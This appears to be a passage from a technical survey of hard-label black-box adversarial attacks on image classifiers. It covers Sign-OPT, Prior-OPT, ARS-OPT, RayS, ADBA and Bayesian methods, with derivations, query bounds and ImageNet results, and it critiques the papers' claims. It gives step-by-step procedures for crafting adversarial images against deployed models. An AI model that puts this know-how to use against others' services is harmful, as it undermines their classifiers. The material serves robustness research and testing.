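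The cosine between Sign-OPT's estimated gradient and the true gradient is low mainly because the attack tests so few of the possible directions. On an ImageNet input, the signs of the slopes in 200 directions give a root-mean-square cosine of 0.03, and the exact slopes would give only 0.036. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* says that Sign-OPT significantly sacrifices gradient accuracy, which is true for a fixed set of directions but misleading for a fixed number of queries.

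The formula also shows that the d/√Q term is avoidable. If g is smooth with constant L, the best step along a direction with cosine γ lowers g by at least γ²‖∇g‖²/(2L). On average γ² is about 2Q/(πd), and all the decreases together cannot exceed the difference between the starting distance g(θ0) and the smallest distance g*. After T steps, the average of ‖∇g‖² is therefore at most about

πdL(g(θ0) − g*)/(QT)

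This bound keeps shrinking as the attack continues. It depends on Q and T only through QT, the total number of sign queries, which is consistent with the finding that Q did not affect the final distortion. The argument requires correct signs and a line search that finds the best step, whereas the published theorem uses a step size fixed in advance.

### Sign-OPT on images

Cheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 100 validation images, again with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. An attack counted as successful if its L2 distortion was below 3.0.

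| Attack | Queries | Mean L2 distortion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 30,000 | 17.40 | 16.6% |
| Boundary Attack | 160,000 | 4.62 | 41.6% |
| OPT | 30,000 | 16.77 | 14% |
| OPT | 160,000 | 4.27 | 34% |
| Sign-OPT | 4,000 | 23.19 | 8% |
| Sign-OPT | 30,000 | 2.99 | 50% |
| Sign-OPT | 160,000 | 1.21 | 90% |
| Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | none | 1.51 | 80% |

With 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached a smaller distortion than OPT did with 160,000. After 4,000 queries, however, Guessing Smart, a version of the Boundary Attack that favours certain kinds of noise, was ahead with a mean distortion of 16.69. Its mean fell only to 12.88 after 160,000 queries.

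The results on the smaller datasets look similar. After 14,000 queries on MNIST, the mean distortion was 1.09 for Sign-OPT and 1.76 for OPT. In targeted attacks on MNIST, Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to match the white-box attack's average distortion of 1.51, while the other label-only attacks needed more than 120,000.

A flat-boundary calculation accounts for much of the difference between the two attacks. If the boundary lies at distance D and the current ray makes a cosine a with the shortest one, the ray's length is D/a. The best step along an estimate with cosine γ raises a² by γ²(1 − a²). Starting from a random direction and ignoring the cost of the line search, N sign queries leave a ray of length

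D/√(1 − e^(−2N/(πd)))

For Sign-OPT on an ImageNet input, the predicted ray length is about 2.9D after 30,000 queries and 1.4D after 160,000. The same calculation for OPT, at 14 queries per distance, gives 8.4D and 3.7D, so OPT's rays should be 2.9 and 2.6 times as long as Sign-OPT's. In the experiment they were 5.6 and 3.5 times as long. If OPT needs ten more bisection queries per distance to measure such small differences, the predicted ratios rise to 3.8 and 3.4. Curved boundaries and pixel limits could explain the rest, but the calculation can't separate their effects.

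### A white-box result is not a minimum

At 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached a mean distortion of 1.21, below the 1.51 of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has full access to the network. This is possible because Carlini and Wagner's attack may not find the smallest distortion that changes the label. It also searches by descent, on an objective with many local minima, and its result depends on the weight c that balances distortion against loss. An attacker with full access could also run Sign-OPT.

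The white-box figures vary between experiments. In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues reported a mean on CIFAR-10 of 0.25 for the white-box attack and 0.13 for their own. In the OPT paper, they had reported 0.10 for the same white-box attack, on a network of the same design and accuracy, after searching for the best c on every image. The two experiments used different samples of 100 images, but a factor of 2.5 suggests that the white-box attack was less well tuned in the later one. Sign-OPT's apparent advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due more to a weak baseline than to a stronger attack. Cheng and colleagues had raised this problem in 2018, observing that the Boundary Attack had looked as good as the white-box attack in earlier experiments only because those used a single value of c.

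The comparison is more favourable on ImageNet, where 1.21 is also below the 1.94 from the OPT paper. It still shows only that these two white-box runs did not reach the minimum.

Later measurements confirm that Sign-OPT starts slowly. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. On a vision transformer, the mean distortion after 2,000 queries was 25.3 for Sign-OPT and 19.4 for HopSkipJumpAttack. Sign-OPT was ahead by 5,000 queries, with a mean of 8.6 against 9.0, and at 10,000 the means were 4.6 and 5.6. The target network mattered more than the choice between these two attacks. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's mean was 4.75 on a ResNet-101 and 9.90 on a Swin Transformer.

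### How few queries could be enough

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved lower bounds for methods that learn about a function only by comparing its values at two points. They consider strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. If every comparison is correct with the same probability, above one half, then for any method there is a function on which the expected error after T comparisons is at least

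c₁ exp(−c₂T/d)

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on T or d. Reaching a given accuracy therefore takes a number of comparisons at least proportional to the number of variables. If the comparisons become less reliable as the two values approach each other, progress is much slower. With Gaussian noise in the values, the error shrinks no faster than √(d/T).

A classifier that always returns the same label for the same image belongs to the first case, and a sign query compares two ray distances. But the bound does not automatically apply, because the ray distance is constant along every ray and so is never strongly convex as a function of all d entries of θ.

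This obstacle is minor because any positive function of direction is the ray distance of some classifier, namely the one that returns the original label for every image whose distance from x0 is less than the function's value in that direction. If the attacker fixes one entry of θ at 1, the other d − 1 entries describe half of all directions, and g can be any positive function of those entries, including the quadratics used in the proof. A method that only compares distances therefore needs a number of queries proportional to d in the worst case.

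Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, point out that the 2012 bounds also require all queries to stay within a bounded, closed set. This matters little for ray search, because the attacker can keep θ at length one. For smooth convex functions at moderate accuracy, their method needs more comparisons than the best methods need exact function values, but only by a logarithmic factor. Since g is not convex, this result doesn't guarantee anything for an attack, but it is consistent with the small loss from replacing slopes with signs.

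A hard-label attacker can do more than compare, since a query may test any distance along any ray. A counting argument covers these queries as well. N answers of one bit each can lead a deterministic attack to at most 2^N different final directions. If the boundary is flat and could face any way, a given direction yields a ray at most r times the shortest length for no more than a share ½(1 − 1/r²)^((d−1)/2) of the possible orientations. To succeed for all of them, the attacker needs at least about

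(d/2) · log₂(1/(1 − 1/r²))

queries. For an ImageNet input and r = 2, this is about 31,000. The flat-boundary formula for Sign-OPT gives about 68,000. The ratio is π ln 2, or about 2.2, for every r, so on such boundaries no label-only attack could improve on Sign-OPT's sign queries by more than this factor without knowing something about the orientation in advance. With 1,000 queries, the same bound rules out any guarantee of a ray shorter than about ten times the minimum.

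## Momentum and help from surrogate models

On an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, Sign-OPT's gradient estimate from 200 sign queries typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the true gradient, so each step is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. An attacker can get a better estimate by using another model or by combining the estimates from many steps.

### A guess from another model

Networks that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, so an adversarial image made for one network sometimes fools another. An attack that relies on this alone sends the target no queries, but its success rate is inconsistent. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* proposes two attacks, Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT, that also use a surrogate, which is a model the attacker fully controls. They take only a guess at the gradient from the surrogate, called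 a prior, and test it on the target.

With one surrogate, a step of Prior-OPT goes as follows:

1. Bisect along the current ray θ on the surrogate to find the surrogate's own ray distance. This takes no queries to the target.
2. At the end of that ray, use back-propagation to compute how the surrogate's margin changes with θ while the distance stays fixed. By the gradient identity, the result is parallel to the gradient of the surrogate's ray distance. Scale it to length one and call it p.
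3. Draw 199 random vectors. From each one, subtract its components along p and along the earlier random vectors, then scale it to length one.
4. Send one sign query to the target for each random vector, add up the signed vectors as in Sign-OPT, and scale the sum to length one. Call it v.
5. Measure the target's ray distance after a small turn towards p and after a small turn towards v. These distances give the slope of g along each vector.
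6. Add p times its slope to v times its slope, and descend against the sum with a line search.

Prior-Sign-OPT omits the two slopes. It sends one sign query for p as well and adds all 200 signed vectors with equal weight.

An attacker with several surrogates also makes their priors perpendicular to each other, because the gradients of related networks can overlap and the estimate would otherwise count the shared part more than once.

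### Why a sign wastes a good prior

Prior-Sign-OPT estimates the gradient as the sum of 200 perpendicular unit vectors, one of which is the prior. Even if the prior points exactly along the true gradient, the estimate's cosine with the gradient is only 1/√200, or about 0.07. Prior-OPT gives a perfect prior all the weight because the slope along every other vector is zero.

Let α be the cosine between the prior and the true gradient. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* derives the expected squared cosine γ² for both estimates. For Prior-OPT with one prior and q vectors in total, it is

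E[γ²] = α² + (1 − α²) · (2(q − 2)/π + 1)/(d − 1)

The first term comes from the prior and the second from the random vectors, which can only find the part of the gradient that the prior misses. For 150,528 input values and 200 vectors, the formulas give these root-mean-square cosines:

| Prior's cosine α | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
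| 0.3 | 0.049 | 0.301 |
| 0.9 | 0.076 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 1 |

Without a prior, Sign-OPT would need about 2,400 sign queries to reach a cosine of 0.1 and about 21,000 to reach 0.3.

On CIFAR-10 images, using a good prior weighted only by a sign can be worse than using no prior. With 200 vectors, Prior-Sign-OPT has a lower expected cosine than Sign-OPT once α exceeds about 0.61. This cannot happen with 200 vectors on an ImageNet input, because Sign-OPT's cosine of 0.03 is below the 0.07 that a perfect prior guarantees.

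The paper also derives that Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT whenever α² exceeds roughly 2/(πd), which for an ImageNet input means a cosine above 0.002. A random vector typically has a larger cosine, so almost any prior would qualify. But the comparison gives both attacks the same number of vectors, and Prior-OPT then has two more distances to measure, which adds about 28 queries at 14 per distance. If Sign-OPT uses those queries for more random vectors, the prior needs a cosine of about 0.011 to compensate. This threshold is still low, but it assumes that the attacker measures the slopes exactly.

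### What surrogates gained on ImageNet

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure* tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean L2 distortion of untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries.

| Target network | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT, one prior | Prior-Sign-OPT, two | Prior-OPT, one prior | Prior-OPT, two | Prior-OPT, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 3.02 | 2.59 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.61 |
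| GC ViT | 7.19 | 6.90 | 5.34 | 5.95 | 3.75 | 2.16 |
| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.25 | 6.33 | 9.62 | 4.90 | 2.58 |
| Vision Transformer | 4.57 | 4.85 | 3.97 | 5.20 | 3.61 | not tested |

The first surrogate was a ResNet-50 for every target. It helped most against ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family, where Prior-OPT reached a distortion of 2.84 with only 5,000 queries. It made little difference against the Swin Transformer, and it made both attacks worse than Sign-OPT against the Vision Transformer. The second surrogate for the three transformers was ConViT, also a vision transformer, and adding it almost halved Prior-OPT's distortion on Swin. A surrogate's resemblance to the target therefore seems to matter more than having a surrogate at all, although the experiment changed the number and type of surrogates at the same time.

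Adding more surrogates eventually stops helping. On ResNet-101, the mean distortion was 1.60 with four priors and 1.61 with five, and each additional prior requires another distance measurement at every step.

The surrogate can also supply the first ray. In untargeted attacks, the attacker can run a white-box attack on the surrogate and start in the direction of the resulting image. On Inception-v4, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, this reduced Prior-OPT's distortion after 2,000 queries from 18.1 to 12.2. After 10,000 queries, however, distortion was higher with this start (4.55) than without it (4.03).

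The paper's conclusion that Prior-OPT significantly outperforms every other method in untargeted attacks does not hold on the Vision Transformer with very few queries. After 1,000 queries, the mean distortion was 26.5 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates but only 12.9 for SQBA with one, ConViT. SQBA adds surrogate gradients to HopSkipJumpAttack. Prior-OPT was ahead by 5,000 queries.

### Why a targeted attack can end worse off

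In targeted attacks on the Vision Transformer, surrogates made Prior-OPT worse. After 20,000 queries, its mean distortion was 11.1 with one surrogate and 12.7 with two, compared with 8.3 for Sign-OPT. Prior-Sign-OPT did slightly better than Sign-OPT, with a mean of 8.0 with one surrogate and 7.5 with two. On Inception-v4, the mean was 16.3 for Sign-OPT, 19.8 for Prior-OPT with one surrogate, and 11.7 for Prior-Sign-OPT with the same surrogate.

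According to *Boosting Ray Search Procedure*, Prior-OPT beats Prior-Sign-OPT in targeted attacks with fewer than 5,000 queries and falls behind later. The results on Inception-v4 fit this pattern, but on the Vision Transformer with two surrogates, Prior-Sign-OPT was already ahead at 2,000 queries, with 38.4 to Prior-OPT's 40.0 (lower is better).

The prior is less reliable in a targeted attack, because a ray that reaches the target class on the target model may miss it on the surrogate. The attacker then substitutes another class on the surrogate, so the prior may describe the boundary of the wrong class. The substitute is the class that the surrogate gives to the image at an L2 distance of 1 beyond the target model's ray distance. If that is the original class, the attacker instead uses the first class other than the original that the surrogate returns within a distance of 200.

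Measurement errors, combined with a poor prior, could explain why measured slopes do worse than signs. With exact measurements, a useless prior would have a slope of zero and get no weight. But the slope along v is only about 3% of the gradient's length, so even a small error in the slope along p can give a useless prior as much weight as all the random vectors together. In Prior-Sign-OPT, the prior never contributes more than one vector in 200. The problem would also get worse late in an attack, when the gradient shrinks but the error in each measured distance does not. This explanation is consistent with the results, but the paper does not test it.

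### Looking ahead

Xu and colleagues keep the sign queries but change how the attack uses the resulting estimates. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adapts Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. Plain gradient descent bases each step only on the latest estimate. An accelerated method also keeps a running record of earlier estimates, called momentum, and computes the next gradient at a point further along in the momentum's direction.

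ARS-OPT therefore maintains two vectors, the search direction θ and the momentum vector m, which start out equal. A step goes as follows:

1. Mix the vectors to get the lookahead direction y = (1 − w)θ + wm, with a weight w between 0 and 1.
2. Send 200 sign queries around y, combine the answers into a vector v of length one, and measure the slope k of the ray distance along v.
3. Set θ to y − kv/L̂, where L̂ is an upper estimate of how fast the gradient of g can change.
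4. Set m to m − (ζ/w)Ckv, where ζ is a step-size factor and C corrects the length of the estimate.

The correction C is needed because kv is the projection of the gradient onto v, and a projection is usually shorter than the original vector. In the straight-boundary example, the gradient at θ = (−1, 0) is (0, 4.44). If v is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is (2.13, 2.84), and if v is (0.8, −0.6), it is (−2.13, 1.60). The sideways parts cancel in the average, which is (0, 2.22). This is half the gradient, so doubling each projection makes the average equal the gradient.

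For q perpendicular random vectors, the projection averages to the gradient multiplied by the mean squared cosine between v and the gradient. ARS-OPT divides by this number, so

C = d / (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

With 200 vectors and an ImageNet input of 150,528 values, C is about 1,180. The rescaled estimate is unbiased, so its average over all random choices equals the gradient. A single estimate is still nearly all noise, because it is typically 34 times as long as the gradient and its cosine with the gradient remains 0.03. The attack uses a very small ζ to keep this noise from dominating the search.

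PARS-OPT adds surrogates to this scheme. It includes each prior with its measured slope, as Prior-OPT does, and applies the correction only to the part of the estimate that comes from random vectors. It uses extra queries to measure the slopes along the priors at θ as well as at y, because the step size depends on how good the priors are.

### A convergence rate that needs convexity

Xu and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the current and the smallest ray distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps. They give a slower rate, (ln T)/T, for a variant of Sign-OPT. The 1/T² theorem covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that the ray distance is smooth and convex. The algorithm as printed requires only a smooth function, whereas its score-based predecessor in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) explicitly requires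 a smooth convex one.

The 1/T² theorem gives no guarantee for an actual attack because it assumes that g is convex. The earlier proof showed that a ray distance that is finite and convex on an open convex cone of directions is constant there. Each open half-space bounded by a plane through the origin is such a cone, and these half-spaces overlap, so g would have to be the same in every direction, leaving the attacker nothing to search for.

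Part of the result might hold under different assumptions. Suppose the boundary is flat, at distance D, and let n be the unit vector towards its nearest point. If the attacker searches only vectors of the form n + z, with z perpendicular to n, the ray distance g is D√(1 + ‖z‖²), which is smooth and convex in z. But this restriction requires knowing n, the direction the attacker is looking for. On curved boundaries, a similar restriction can make g convex near a local minimum, so acceleration could have a guarantee there, but only for reaching that minimum.

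Without convexity, smoothness alone gives a much weaker result. *Square Attack* (2019), which uses score-based random search, proves that this kind of search drives the gradient towards zero and notes that little more can be expected in non-convex optimisation without stronger conditions.

Even for a convex function, the proven advantage would arrive too late to matter in these experiments. Let E be the mean squared cosine of the estimate, Δ the initial gap to the minimum, L the smoothness constant and R a bound on the distance to the best direction. A standard argument for plain descent with the same estimates bounds the remaining gap by

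1 / (1/Δ + TE/(2LR²))

If L̂ equals L and the free constant is chosen optimally, the accelerated bound differs from the unaccelerated one only in having (TE)² in place of TE, so it is smaller only when TE exceeds 1. For an ImageNet input, E is about 0.00085, so this takes roughly 1,180 steps, or 236,000 sign queries. For the larger inputs of Inception-v4, it takes about 421,000 queries. If the gradient stayed constant, it would also start to outweigh the noise in a sum of all the rescaled estimates at this point.

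Xu and colleagues stopped at 20,000 queries, so the theorem cannot explain the gains they measured.

### What momentum gained

Four of the five researchers had also worked on Prior-OPT. The experiments again used 1,000 ImageNet images. The surrogates were Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for attacks on Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT for attacks on the Swin Transformer. The table gives mean L2 distortions after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.

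| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT-S, two surrogates | 3.45 | 8.33 | 3.85 | 4.80 |

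Without a surrogate, ARS-OPT cut the distortion of targeted attacks on Swin by almost two thirds, but it was slightly worse than Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. With two surrogates, acceleration also made almost no difference in these untargeted attacks by 10,000 queries, although after 2,000 queries the accelerated PARS-OPT had a distortion of 9.9, compared with 13.4 for Prior-OPT.

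Xu and colleagues attribute the targeted results to the lookahead direction, which they say stabilises the search and reduces the risk of getting stuck in local minima. But ARS-OPT also replaces the line search with a fixed step size and limits the length of the gradient estimate, so the comparison with Sign-OPT does not isolate the effect of momentum. Their ablation figures plot quantities from the convergence theory, such as ζ and the upper bound, and do not compare attacks with and without the momentum vector.

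The "-S" versions draw their random vectors from a subspace of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 dimensions. For ARS-OPT, this reduced distortion by 42% to 58% in all four columns. In targeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S had the lowest distortion in the table without using a surrogate, and adding two surrogates increased its distortion. A smaller search space also suits momentum better, since the threshold TE = 1 corresponds to about 15,000 sign queries with 9,408 variables.

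Xu and colleagues also attacked a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if its L2 distortion was below √(0.001d), which is about 12.3 for a 224 × 224 image.

| Attack on CLIP, 10,000 queries | Mean L2 distortion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 35.71 | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | 24.02 | 30.7% |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 18.15 | 51.4% |
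| PARS-OPT, ResNet-50 | 11.55 | 65.8% |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 10.43 | 73.4% |
| PARS-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 8.38 | 78.8% |

Here a single ResNet-50 surrogate helped more than momentum did, even though it had made both surrogate attacks on the Vision Transformer less effective. Momentum was slow to help when the attacker had two surrogates. After 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT succeeded on 48.7% of images and Prior-OPT on 50.1%.

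### Does an attack with a surrogate still use labels alone?

Whether an attack that uses a surrogate still counts as hard-label depends on whether "labels alone" describes the target's answers or everything the attacker knows. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* classes Prior-OPT as a hard-label attack, and the target does return only labels. Every gradient comes from a model that the attacker runs, and only the target's answers determine whether a direction reaches the decision boundary at a shorter distance. But under the strict definition in *GuidedRay*, the attacker also has no access to the target's training data. A surrogate trained on the same images gives the attacker some of the information they contain.

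The counting argument behind the query lower bound for flat boundaries assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the boundary's orientation beforehand. A surrogate provides information about that orientation, so Prior-OPT can beat the bound even though each query still yields at most one bit.

The attacker needs to know more about the target in some experiments than in others. In one test on a defended model, Xu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Their surrogate was another adversarially trained ResNet-50, with a limit of 4/255. To choose that surrogate, an attacker would need to know or guess both the target's architecture and its defence. The surrogates used against CLIP were much less like the target, but they still reduced the distortion.

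The surrogate also needs an output for the original class, or the attacker cannot compute the surrogate's margin. If the target uses ImageNet classes, the attacker can download a suitable network. If it uses its own classes, the attacker has to match them to another model's classes or train a surrogate. When the attacker queries the target to label the training images, those queries should count toward the attack's total, but published query counts leave them out because they start after the surrogate is finished.

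The distinction matters less in a robustness test, because the model's owner can usually supply a good surrogate and any adversarial image found this way is a real failure. The results for Sign-OPT, ARS-OPT and ARS-OPT-S in these tables are more relevant for estimating what an outsider could do with an unfamiliar service.

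## Searching without gradients: fixed directions and small query budgets

OPT, Sign-OPT and their successors can turn the ray by any amount, and they use most of their queries to estimate which way to turn it. If distortion is limited in the L∞ norm, the attacker can instead consider only directions in which each entry is 1 or −1, and move between them by flipping signs. This search needs no gradient estimate, step size or line search.

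### Why an L∞ limit suggests plus and minus one

An L∞ limit of ε lets each pixel value change independently by up to ε, so the permitted changes form a box with 2^d corners. Suppose the boundary is flat and the margin has gradient w. Changing the i-th value by ε lowers the margin by at most ε|w_i|, so the attacker does best by changing every value by the full ε and only has to choose the signs. The best direction has −1 where w_i is positive and 1 where it is negative. It reaches the boundary at an L∞ distance of m(x0) / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

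White-box attacks tend to end at corners too. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full ε according to the sign of the loss gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. Chen and Gu cite earlier experiments in which PGD's results lay mostly at the corners of the box as a reason to search there. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, go further and write that earlier papers proved the best change lies at a corner.

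That is true of a flat boundary but not in general. Suppose a two-pixel image is adversarial exactly when the first pixel has risen by at least 0.1 and the second has changed by no more than 0.05. Raising the first pixel alone by 0.1 succeeds, but all four sign directions miss the adversarial region, so the distance to the boundary along each is infinite.

Restricting the search to sign directions also lengthens the perturbation in the L2 norm. With a flat boundary, the distance to the boundary along the best sign direction is √d‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times the shortest distance, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of w. If the entries look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, this factor is about 1.25. If the gradient is spread evenly over 1% of the pixel values and zero elsewhere, it is 10.

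### RayS: flip, test, bisect

Chen and Gu's attack, RayS, starts from the all-ones direction and treats the best distance so far as infinite. It then repeats three steps:

1. Flip the signs of one block of values in the best direction so far.
2. Test the new direction with one query at the best distance so far, and bisect only if the image is adversarial.
3. Go on to the next block. After the last one, cut the image into twice as many blocks.

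The test is Sign-OPT's sign query, but Chen and Gu act on each answer at once instead of adding it to a gradient estimate.

This example uses an image of four pixels, all at 0.5, with a margin of 0.8 and w = (−3, 1, 2, 4). The attacker does not know the margin or w. The first block is the whole image. The first query is at infinite distance, but clipping stops every pixel at 0, so the queried image is black. Distances in the table are measured in the L∞ norm.

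| Block flipped | New direction | Query at | Label | Best distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | (−, −, −, −) | infinity | adversarial | 0.2 |
| pixels 1 and 2 | (+, +, −, −) | 0.2 | adversarial | 0.1 |
| pixels 3 and 4 | (+, +, +, +) | 0.1 | original | 0.1 |
| pixel 1 | (−, +, −, −) | 0.1 | original | 0.1 |
| pixel 2 | (+, −, −, −) | 0.1 | adversarial | 0.08 |
| pixel 3 | (+, −, +, −) | 0.08 | original | 0.08 |
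| pixel 4 | (+, −, −, +) | 0.08 | original | 0.08 |

The attack takes seven test queries and three bisections. With a tolerance of 0.001, the bisections need 10, 8 and 7 queries, which brings the total to 32. The four rejected directions take only one query each. The result is the smallest possible L∞ change, since 0.8 / (3 + 1 + 2 + 4) = 0.08. Its L2 length is 0.16, about 10% longer than the shortest ray.

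Chen and Gu prove that, given enough queries, a version of the attack that flips one entry at a time ends at a direction that no single flip improves. If the boundary is flat and the distance to it along that direction is finite, this direction is the best of all 2^d, because flipping entry i helps exactly when it has the wrong sign for w_i, whatever the other entries are. If the boundary is curved, the search can stop early at a direction that could be improved only by flipping several entries at once.

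Testing the values of an ImageNet input one at a time would take at least 150,528 queries, so the attack relies on flipping them in blocks. The stages with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096 blocks need 8,191 tests in total, so an attack limited to 10,000 queries never flips fewer than about 18 values together. Most attacks end much earlier. On a ResNet-50, half of the successful attacks took no more than 296 queries, when each block still had at least 588 values.

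### What RayS achieved, and by which measure

In 2020 Chen and Gu ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per network, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the share of images on which each attack found an adversarial example within the L∞ limit.

| Network | Limit | RayS | HopSkipJumpAttack | Sign-OPT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 100% | 91.2% | 62.8% | 20.9% |
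| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 60.1% | 31.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 19.9% | 36.0% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 98.9% | 23.7% | 39.9% | 21.9% |

Chen and Gu acknowledge that the competing attacks were designed for the L2 norm, so the gap reflects both the choice of objective and the quality of the search.

They also attacked five defended CIFAR-10 networks with up to 40,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.031. Two of the defences, adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy against robustness, were well established. The other three were new and had better reported results. The table gives each network's accuracy under RayS and under two 100-step white-box attacks, PGD with the cross-entropy loss and PGD with the margin loss.

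| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

The white-box attacks were slightly stronger on the first two networks, but on the other three they overestimated robustness by 10 to 28 percentage points. Chen and Gu suspect that the loss functions caused this. Two images can have the same cross-entropy loss because they give the original class the same probability, even if one other class is almost as probable in one image and the remaining probability is spread over many classes in the other. A hard-label attack instead compares points on the decision boundary, where the one closer to the original image is always better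 for the attacker.

In a success rate within a distortion limit, a near miss counts the same as a distant one. If the limit is 0.031, an attack that reaches 0.02 on half of the images and 0.5 on the rest has a higher success rate than one that reaches 0.04 on every image, even though its mean distortion is much larger. Chen and Gu therefore also report the average distance over all test images. On the adversarially trained network, it was 0.038 for RayS, 0.060 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.202 for Sign-OPT.

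Query counts need similar care because they usually cover only successful attacks. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack had a lower median query count than RayS (183 versus 296), but it succeeded on only a fifth of the images, presumably the easiest ones.

### ADBA: choosing between directions without measuring them

RayS still bisects whenever a direction passes its test. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this bisection by testing directions in pairs. Their attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then queries both at the best distance so far. If both keep the original label, the attack keeps the old direction. If only one is adversarial, it has the shorter ray (assuming that each ray crosses the boundary once), and the attack adopts it without measuring its distance to the boundary. If both are adversarial, the attack lowers the trial distance and tries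 again, raising the distance if neither is then adversarial. It stops when only one is adversarial or the interval is narrower than 0.002.

How quickly the answers differ depends on the trial distance. If a is the probability that a candidate's ray distance is below the trial distance, and the two candidates' distances are independent, the answers differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability reaches its maximum of one half when the trial distance is the median ray distance. The attack then needs an average of two attempts at two queries each, or four queries per pair. RayS uses about ten queries for one bisection.

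Wang and colleagues found the median by fitting a curve to measured ray distances. Most candidates were only slightly better than the current direction, and half of the area under the curve lies above about 73% of the best distance. ADBA-md, the version that uses this curve, needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair, while the version that always tries the midpoint needed 4.3 to 4.8. These averages do not confirm the derivation, because they presumably include pairs in which both candidates failed immediately, after two queries. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the two candidates share most of their entries.

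An adopted direction keeps the trial distance as its recorded distance, even if its true distance is much shorter, so the search can leave a better direction for a worse one. In the four-pixel example, suppose the attack has reached (−, −, −, −) at 0.2. The first pair leads it to (+, +, −, −) and the second to (+, −, −, −), which is the best direction, with a true distance of 0.08. The recorded distance is still 0.2. In the third pair, flipping pixel 3 gives an adversarial image at 0.2 and flipping pixel 4 does not, so the attack moves to (+, −, +, −), whose true distance is 0.133. It never checks whether the new direction has a shorter true distance than the old one. Wang and colleagues left out this check because in preliminary experiments it doubled the number of queries for very little improvement.

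On real images, the saving outweighed such mistakes. In untargeted attacks on six ImageNet networks, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, both RayS and ADBA-md succeeded on at least 98.8% of images. Depending on the network, RayS averaged 470 to 1,244 queries per success, and ADBA-md averaged 198 to 686.

### Bayesian optimisation with fewer than 1,000 queries

In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) fix a limit on the size of the perturbation and search for any adversarial image within it, on a budget of 1,000 queries. Their objective is 0 for success and −1 for failure, so they do not measure distance to the decision boundary.

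Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to past queries. The model predicts a value and an uncertainty for every untried point, with similar predictions for nearby points. The attacker queries the point with the largest expected improvement, adds the result to the data and refits the model. The method works poorly with many variables, so Shukla and colleagues search over a coarse pattern of at most 18 × 18 values in three colours, or 972 variables, and enlarge it to the size of the image. For L2 limits, they use low-frequency waves instead of coarse pixels.

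After five random starting points, the attack continues until its first success. Every failure has the value −1, so the attack's model has no slope to follow until then. As Shukla and colleagues point out, the model still records where uncertainty is large, which directs the search away from earlier failures. The search therefore resembles well-spread sampling more than descent. For L∞ attacks, the starting values come from a standard normal distribution. About 96% of such values exceed 0.05 in absolute value, so clipping them to ±0.05 produces almost pure sign patterns on a coarse grid.

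In untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks with that limit, the success rates were:

| Network | Bayesian attack | Sign-OPT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 44.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
| VGG16 | 78.5% | 15.9% | 7.5% |

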